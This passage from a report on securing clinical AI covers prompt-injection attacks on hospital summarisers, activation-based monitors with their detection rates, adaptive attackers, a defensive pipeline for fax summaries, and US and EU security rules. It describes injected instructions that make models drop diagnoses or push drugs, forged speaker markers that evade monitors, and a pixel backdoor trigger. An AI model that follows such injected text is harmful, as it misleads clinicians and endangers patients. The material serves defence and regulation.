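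Checking a MedQA case takes about 8,000 tokens, which works out to $2 per 1,000 cases. Real records are much longer, and the small model needs one call per sentence. At 25 sentences a page, a 200-page record would take 5,000 calls. That would probably still cost less than a dollar, but the hospital would have to run many calls at once to finish before the appointment. Nobody has tested the method on summaries, which contain many statements, whereas an exam question has one answer.

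### Reading a model's internal activity

When a prompt injection makes a model leave something out of a summary, there may be no false statement to check. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such attacks in the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it writes. They used a natural-language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description, which trains the first to include the information needed to do so.

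In one experiment, Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, received 50 hospital discharge letters containing an injection. One attack was an instruction to write a reassuring summary without any diagnoses, and another was an instruction to favour two particular drugs while appearing neutral. A separate model then judged either Gemma's answer or a description of Gemma's activations, without seeing the letter. This protects the judge because the injected text never enters its prompt.

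The researchers delivered each attack either as a fake hospital style guide or by forging the markers that tell the model who is speaking.

| Attack on Gemma 3 | Caught from the answer | Caught from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, style guide | 4% | 98% |
| Omit diagnoses, forged markers | 2% | 90% |
| Favour two drugs, style guide | 24% | 78% |
| Favour two drugs, forged markers | 0% | 14% |

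In one case, the activations translated to a phrase about using positive, reassuring language throughout, while the answer simply read like good news about the patient. The method did worst on the most effective drug attack, which used forged markers. Gemma recommended one of the attacker's drugs in all 50 answers, and the monitor caught seven. On Llama 3.3, the monitor caught nearly all the omissions but flagged the forged-marker drug attack no more often than clean letters.

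Gemma had false alarms on one clean letter in 50 for each attack type, and Llama on up to six in 50. At 10,000 documents a day, a 2% rate would mean 200 false alarms and a 12% rate would mean 1,200, but samples of 50 are too small to estimate either rate precisely.

The monitor also needs access to the model's activations, a describing model trained for that model, and a description for every token of the answer, so it is expensive to run. The judge was told the general types of attack in the study, and nobody has yet tried an attack designed to evade the monitor. For now it is a promising research tool that a hospital could try on a sample of summaries.

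### Clinician review

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch bad summaries. Hauke and colleagues asked two physicians to look for manipulation in 234 of Gemma's answers, and the physicians flagged almost none of the answers with missing diagnoses. They saw only the answers, and might have caught the omissions if they had also had the letters. But many doctors will use summaries without reading the letters.

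Review works better when the software makes it quick to compare a summary with its source. If each statement in the summary links to the sentence it came from, a doctor can check a surprising one in a few seconds. The links do not help with omissions, because missing information has no statement to link from.

Staff can look for omissions by comparing a random sample of summaries with the full records. This can detect widespread manipulation but will rarely catch an attack on one patient. Suppose Calder Point produces 1,000 summaries a day and checks 20. If an attack affects 5% of the summaries, perhaps through a shared document, that day's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If the attack affects a single patient's summary, the chance is 2%.

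### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks written in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that could learn which attempts had succeeded and improve on them. Tests with fixed attacks often greatly overstated how well a defence worked, although some designs that restrict an agent's actions remained effective. A hospital should ask a vendor whether anyone has tested its defence against an attacker that learns from earlier attempts, and should treat a perfect score on a public benchmark with suspicion.

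One defence, Progent, has the model write a list of permitted actions for each request. It withstood attacks when Ma and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, but attacks got past it on 14 of the 15 mostly smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested. If a hospital uses a small model, its engineers should write the permissions themselves.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague and the action depended on the document's contents. For example, "Deal with this letter" is riskier than "list the medication changes in this letter".

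### Protecting the fax summariser

Calder Point's summariser does the same job for every patient, so the hospital does not need a model to plan the work. Its engineers can write the plan once, as ordinary software, and avoid most of the extra task failures that CaMeL causes.

1. The software fetches one patient's record with read-only access. The model has no tools, so it cannot send messages, place orders or open web pages.
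2. A separate model call reads each fax by itself and fills in a fixed form with the sender, the date, reported diagnoses and any proposed changes to medicines or allergies. An instruction in the fax cannot affect how the model reads the rest of the record.
3. The software copies allergies and current medicines directly from the health record's structured lists into the summary. Kearns suggests a similar bypass for test results but has not tested it.
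4. Another model call summarises the hospital's own notes. The software adds the fax forms in a separate section that names each sender and marks the contents as unconfirmed.
5. An output check flags any conflict between the structured lists and the rest of the summary. It also removes links and images, because an image address can carry patient data to an outside server when the page loads.
6. A pharmacist or nurse must approve any change to the allergy or medicine lists that is based on a fax.

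A fax from an outside practice might state that specialist tests have ruled out a patient's penicillin allergy, and contain hidden text instructing the model to leave the allergy out. The model may follow that instruction, but it cannot change the allergy list. The doctor still sees "penicillin" there, with the practice's claim in a separate section and a warning that the two conflict. The pharmacist phones the practice on a known number before anyone edits the record.

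If the hospital receives 300 faxes a day and 5% lead to such a proposed change, the pharmacist has 15 to check, few enough to read properly. The approval screen should show the exact change and the original sentence from the fax rather than rely on the model's description of either, since a model following injected instructions could describe a dangerous change as routine.

Some attacks would still work. If the penicillin allergy appears only in an old free-text note, there is no structured entry to copy, and the summary may omit it. If a clinician has pasted a sentence from a fax into a progress note, the model will treat it as the hospital's own text. A fax can also contain a false report of a normal heart scan that nothing in the record contradicts. The summary will attribute the scan to the outside practice, but a busy doctor may still believe it.

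Calder Point can test for these cases with invented patients whose records contain planted faxes and notes. It should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and include clean records to count false alarms and lost information.

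## What regulators and health-sector bodies require

HIPAA requires Calder Point to assess and reduce risks to patient data, and the vendor of the hospital's X-ray classifier must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the product is secure. Both duties are binding but general, and no US federal law specifically requires the hospital to test its summariser with planted faxes. Most of the detail is in guidance, which an organisation may depart from if it meets the law in another way.

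The hospital's classifier is a medical device, so device law applies to the company that sells it. Calder Point built the summariser for its own use and has not sought FDA permission to market it, so the law on device applications does not apply to it. HIPAA covers the hospital's handling of patient data in both systems.

### Section 524B: binding law for device makers

Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It sets cybersecurity requirements for companies that ask the FDA to let them market a "cyber device". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

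- Give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including how it will disclose them.
- Maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.
- Release patches on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
- Give the FDA a software bill of materials.

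If researchers found a critical flaw in the MONAI version inside Calder Point's classifier, Section 524B would require the vendor to patch it without waiting for the next scheduled update. The section does not mention training data or model weights, so a bill of materials that listed MONAI and PyTorch but none of the datasets would probably satisfy it. The law requires the vendor to give the list to the FDA, not to the hospital. The FDA recommends sharing it with users, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it should require it in the contract.

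The duties in Section 524B arise when a company submits an application, so they don't apply to an X-ray machine that the FDA cleared in 2019 until the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new submission. Much of the equipment in hospitals may never have gone through this review.

### The FDA's final cybersecurity guidance

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains what the agency expects in an application. Its recommendations are not binding. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the new version as a technical update that mandates no specific technical measures. The update was mainly meant to match the FDA's new quality regulation, which took effect on 2 February. That regulation is binding and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to verify and validate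 their designs.

The agency reads "ability to connect to the internet" broadly. A USB port is enough, because a technician might plug something into it during servicing. A portable X-ray machine that works without a network would therefore probably count as a cyber device. The guidance also covers devices with no connections.

Several of the FDA's recommendations apply naturally to models. A device should refuse any update whose signature is missing or invalid, and the manufacturer should also sign the version number to prevent rollback attacks. For the rare case where a hospital needs an older version, the FDA suggests signing a separate authorisation for the downgrade. It also recommends checking that nobody has altered incoming data, but warns that cryptographic checks do not show that the data are valid.

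The guidance is less helpful on stolen weights. It recommends keeping data confidential if disclosure could lead to patient harm, and gives cryptographic keys as an example. The privacy of health information is outside its scope. It offers little direction to a vendor that encrypts its weights to protect its investment, although the vendor could reasonably argue that theft could lead to patient harm, because a thief might use a stolen classifier to practise attacks on patients' scans.

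#### Tests and their consequences

The FDA recommends that applications include evidence from four kinds of testing.

- Requirements testing checks that the manufacturer implemented every planned security feature.
- Threat mitigation testing checks that each control works against the threat it is meant to stop.
- Vulnerability testing includes scanning for known flaws, analysing the code and fuzz testing, which means sending the device malformed or unexpected inputs.
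- Penetration testing means having people try to break in.

A penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, along with the test's scope, duration, methods and results. If an outside company did the testing, the FDA asks for its original report, not the manufacturer's summary. After release, the manufacturer should repeat the tests at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year.

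A manufacturer that ignores these recommendations may be unable to sell its product. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) application, which must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In the guidance's example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks encryption against a recently identified threat. The FDA may ask for more test data and, if those are inadequate, would probably reject the claim of equivalence.

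### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft addresses attacks on training data and models more directly. It gives seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or make worse. Four are data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion and data leakage. The other three are overfitting, model bias and performance drift. An attacker could cause overfitting by making a model fit its training data so closely that it performs badly on modified patient data. They could also manipulate data to introduce or worsen bias, including through a backdoor, or cause performance drift by gradually shifting the input data so that predictions get worse.

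The FDA's list mixes methods of attack with their effects. Overfitting and drift usually happen without an attacker, so a manufacturer that finds either still has to work out the cause. The list omits prompt injection and direct tampering with stored weights. The FDA presents the listed threats only as examples, so a manufacturer cannot assume that other threats are outside the review.

At a minimum, the draft asks for fuzz testing and penetration testing, and an explanation of why these tests suit the model's risks. It also asks for diagrams and text showing how an attack on each important function could affect the device. The manufacturer should describe its access controls, any encryption and its method for removing identifying details from sensitive data.

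The suggested controls against poisoning include validating data, looking for anomalies and checking hashes. Those against evasion are strict input checks and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on deliberately altered inputs. The FDA suggests differential privacy, secure multi-party computation, watermarking and continuous monitoring to counter forged data that cause overfitting or bias.

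That last group is poorly suited to the problem, because watermarks do not prevent bias, differential privacy offers no useful guarantee against hundreds of forged records, and multi-party computation can hide bad updates. The draft covers side effects more carefully, with a request that manufacturers explain how they handle the accuracy loss that differential privacy or adversarial training can cause.

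#### Still a draft

The FDA had not finalised the draft guidance by October 2026. According to the FDA, it was on the lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version will still be non-binding guidance, but a vendor planning an application now would be unwise to ignore the draft.

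The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which includes language models. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is not guidance. The FDA paper's 26 questions fall into five categories: risk assessment, evaluation before marketing, monitoring afterwards, files on foundation models, and AI agents. Cybersecurity is not one of the categories, though it could come up under several of them. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Device rules are therefore least developed for generative models, the kind most exposed to prompt injection.

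### AAMI CR515 and the questions reviewers ask

AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical technology, published CR515:2025, a voluntary report on the security of machine-learning devices. The FDA has formally recognised it. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that CR515 describes 15 types of threat across a model's life, including poisoning of data or weights, evasion, model inversion, membership inference, tampering with a model's output and attacks through machine-learning libraries.

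CR515 supplements a general AAMI standard, SW96, on managing security risks. A manufacturer uses CR515 to work out which threats apply at each stage of the model's life, how each could harm a patient and what to do about it. Calder Point's vendor would consider someone altering the X-rays going into the classifier, and also someone altering its probabilities on their way to the radiologist. The FDA's seven examples do not include tampering with outputs.

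Hogan Lovells also reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning and access to personal data. Companies are often surprised by detailed questions about products that have only a USB port and no internet connection. This is an impression from one firm's clients, without any counts, and the firm sells advice on such questions. But it fits the FDA's broad definition of a cyber device, and it suggests that reviewers are already acting on concerns in the draft.

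### HIPAA: binding law for hospitals

The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, and vendors that handle electronic patient data for them, to analyse the risks to those data, reduce the risks to a reasonable level, control access, record activity and re-evaluate their safeguards periodically. The rule does not mention machine learning, but Calder Point has to include the summariser in its risk analysis because it processes patient records. Calder Point should also include the summariser's weights.

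The rule divides its detailed measures into "required" and "addressable". Encrypting stored patient data is addressable, which means the hospital must do it if it is reasonable and appropriate. In deciding this, the hospital may consider its size, its technical abilities and the cost. If encryption is not reasonable and appropriate, the hospital must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. Calder Point would struggle to justify leaving the summariser's weights unencrypted, since decrypting them adds little delay.

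In January 2025, HHS proposed the largest revision of the HIPAA Security Rule in more than a decade. It would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and require an inventory of technology assets, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. It would also require network segmentation, encryption with limited exceptions, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year.

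None of this is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the proposal from "final rule stage" to "long-term action". McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) also reports the reclassification. Clark Hill thinks HHS may be reviewing whether the proposal fits the current administration's policies, or considering a narrower version. Calder Point has to comply with the existing rule, but encryption and segmentation are worth having whatever HHS decides.

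### The sector council's voluntary guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 guide gives hospitals the most detailed guidance of these documents. It calls for hashing and signature checks before a model goes into use, AES-256 encryption, and segmented environments. It also covers red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and tells hospitals to monitor for prompt injection.

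The guide uses "must" for baseline requirements, "should" for strongly recommended practices and "may" for optional ones. These words have no legal force. Using the guide is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance with any law. The Health Sector Coordinating Council expects a hospital that adopts the guide to turn each "must" into an internal rule and enforce it.

Some of its most useful advice is about deciding whether to use a tool that has a security problem. If the problem could endanger patients and nobody can mitigate it, the hospital should not use the tool, however clinically valuable it is. If the problem does not directly threaten patients, the hospital may accept the risk in writing, with other protections and a deadline for fixing the problem. The heads of security, medicine and privacy can each take an unresolved dispute to senior management.

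The guide also advises hospitals to ask whether the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan for a device. Such a plan lets a vendor make updates within limits agreed in advance, without a new application. Calder Point needs to know those limits because its classifier's vendor retrains the model periodically. An authorised plan does not show that a retrained model works well on the hospital's own patients.

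A compliance officer should still check the guide's legal references against the laws, because in one place the HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules are labeled as Section 524B, which covers device makers.

### Europe: the AI Act and medical device law

If Calder Point's vendor sells the classifier in Europe, it also has to consider Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Unlike Section 524B, Article 15 includes AI-specific attacks in a binding requirement, but it does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other technique.

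An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and medical device law requires an independent body to assess it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the X-ray classifier would almost certainly be high-risk. The regulation already requires developers to manage information security and specify the IT protections the device needs.

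The AI Act adds its requirements to this process. The independent body checks both sets of requirements in the same assessment, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents. A European hospital using the classifier would have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

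As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it proposed applying the requirements to medical devices through later rules under device law instead of directly. A manufacturer can safely plan for the 2027 date, and should check the current consolidated text before relying on either change.

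### The controls compared

In the table, "absent" means that the document does not specifically call for the control. A regulator might still expect the control under a general duty, such as providing reasonable assurance of security. The table omits CR515 because that document is mainly a guide to identifying threats.

| Document | Data integrity | Signing | Weight encryption | Separate environments | Prompt injection testing |
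|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (binding) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| FDA guidance, February 2026 | Recommended | Recommended for software and updates | Recommended if disclosure could harm patients | Absent | Absent |
| FDA draft, January 2025 | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Recommended for test data only | Absent |
| HIPAA Security Rule (binding) | Required for patient data | Absent | Addressable if the weights contain patient data | Absent | Absent |
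| Health Sector Coordinating Council guide | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended through monitoring and red teaming |
| AI Act, Article 15 (binding once it applies) | Required where appropriate | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Only the voluntary guide covers all five controls. A hospital or vendor could comply with the specific wording of every binding text discussed here without signing a weight file or testing for prompt injection.

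### Do the texts explain how to test a control?

The FDA's guidance is fairly specific about what a test report should contain, but not about what counts as a pass. This is less of a problem for ordinary software, because everyone agrees that a device has failed if a penetration tester can log in without a password. But a model can resist an attack 95% of the time, and none of these texts establishes whether that is good enough.

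The two tests that the AI draft sets as a minimum, fuzz testing and penetration testing, also miss some of the threats it lists. Fuzz testing could reveal that the classifier crashes when an X-ray's header gives an impossible image size, but it is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a square of nine pixels in one corner, all at maximum brightness, and each pixel has 256 possible levels. A random image would contain the trigger about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. Penetration testers might find a way to replace the weights, but would not normally discover that the vendor trained them on poisoned images.

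For prompt injection, a useful requirement would specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker can see and change, the number of attempts and what counts as success. The number of attempts matters a great deal because even if 20 planted faxes all fail to mislead the summariser, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. After 300 failures with no successes, it is probably below 1%, but only for attacks like those tested. The test should also let the attacker revise the text after a failure.

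Writing exact tests into law has drawbacks, because attacks change faster than regulations and developers can tune a model to pass a published benchmark. The AI Act sets no benchmarks or measurement methods itself, but tells the Commission to encourage their development. A sensible compromise would be to require manufacturers to report their AI-specific tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and to let reviewers judge the results against the risk. The FDA's existing format for penetration test reports would need only modest additions to cover these tests.

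### The burden on small hospitals

The current HIPAA rule allows requirements to vary with a hospital's size and resources. The proposed update would allow less variation, since a 25-bed hospital would need a penetration test every year, just as a large one would.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council adjusts its advice on AI oversight to hospital size. Hospitals with fewer than 200 beds can assign oversight to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator, while those with more than 500 should have a dedicated committee. The council suggests that a small hospital set its own threshold for creating a formal committee, such as five active AI systems or one high-risk system. Under that example, a single sepsis predictor or X-ray classifier could trigger the requirement. A small hospital would probably do better to set a higher threshold and have its existing patient safety committee review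 the model properly.

A small hospital may not have time even for the paperwork. If it uses six AI products and needs 20 hours to assess each one, the assessments will take 120 hours, or three weeks' work for one person, before anyone has checked a signature or separated a network. Much of this work is the same everywhere, so hospitals that use the same product could share one technical assessment. Each would still have to check the product against its own network and patients.

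Small hospitals also depend heavily on their vendors. A hospital that buys every model can't hash the training data or keep the developers away from the test set. It can ask the vendor for the bill of materials, evidence of signed updates, a summary of the latest penetration test and the end-of-support date. The FDA already recommends giving users the bill of materials and any known end-of-support date, so a vendor should be able to supply those two with little extra work.

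A small hospital that fine-tunes its own language model takes on most of the work that a vendor would do, without the FDA review that a vendor's device might get. If it cannot sign the weights, control access to them and test the model with planted documents, it should buy a supported product or go without a language model.
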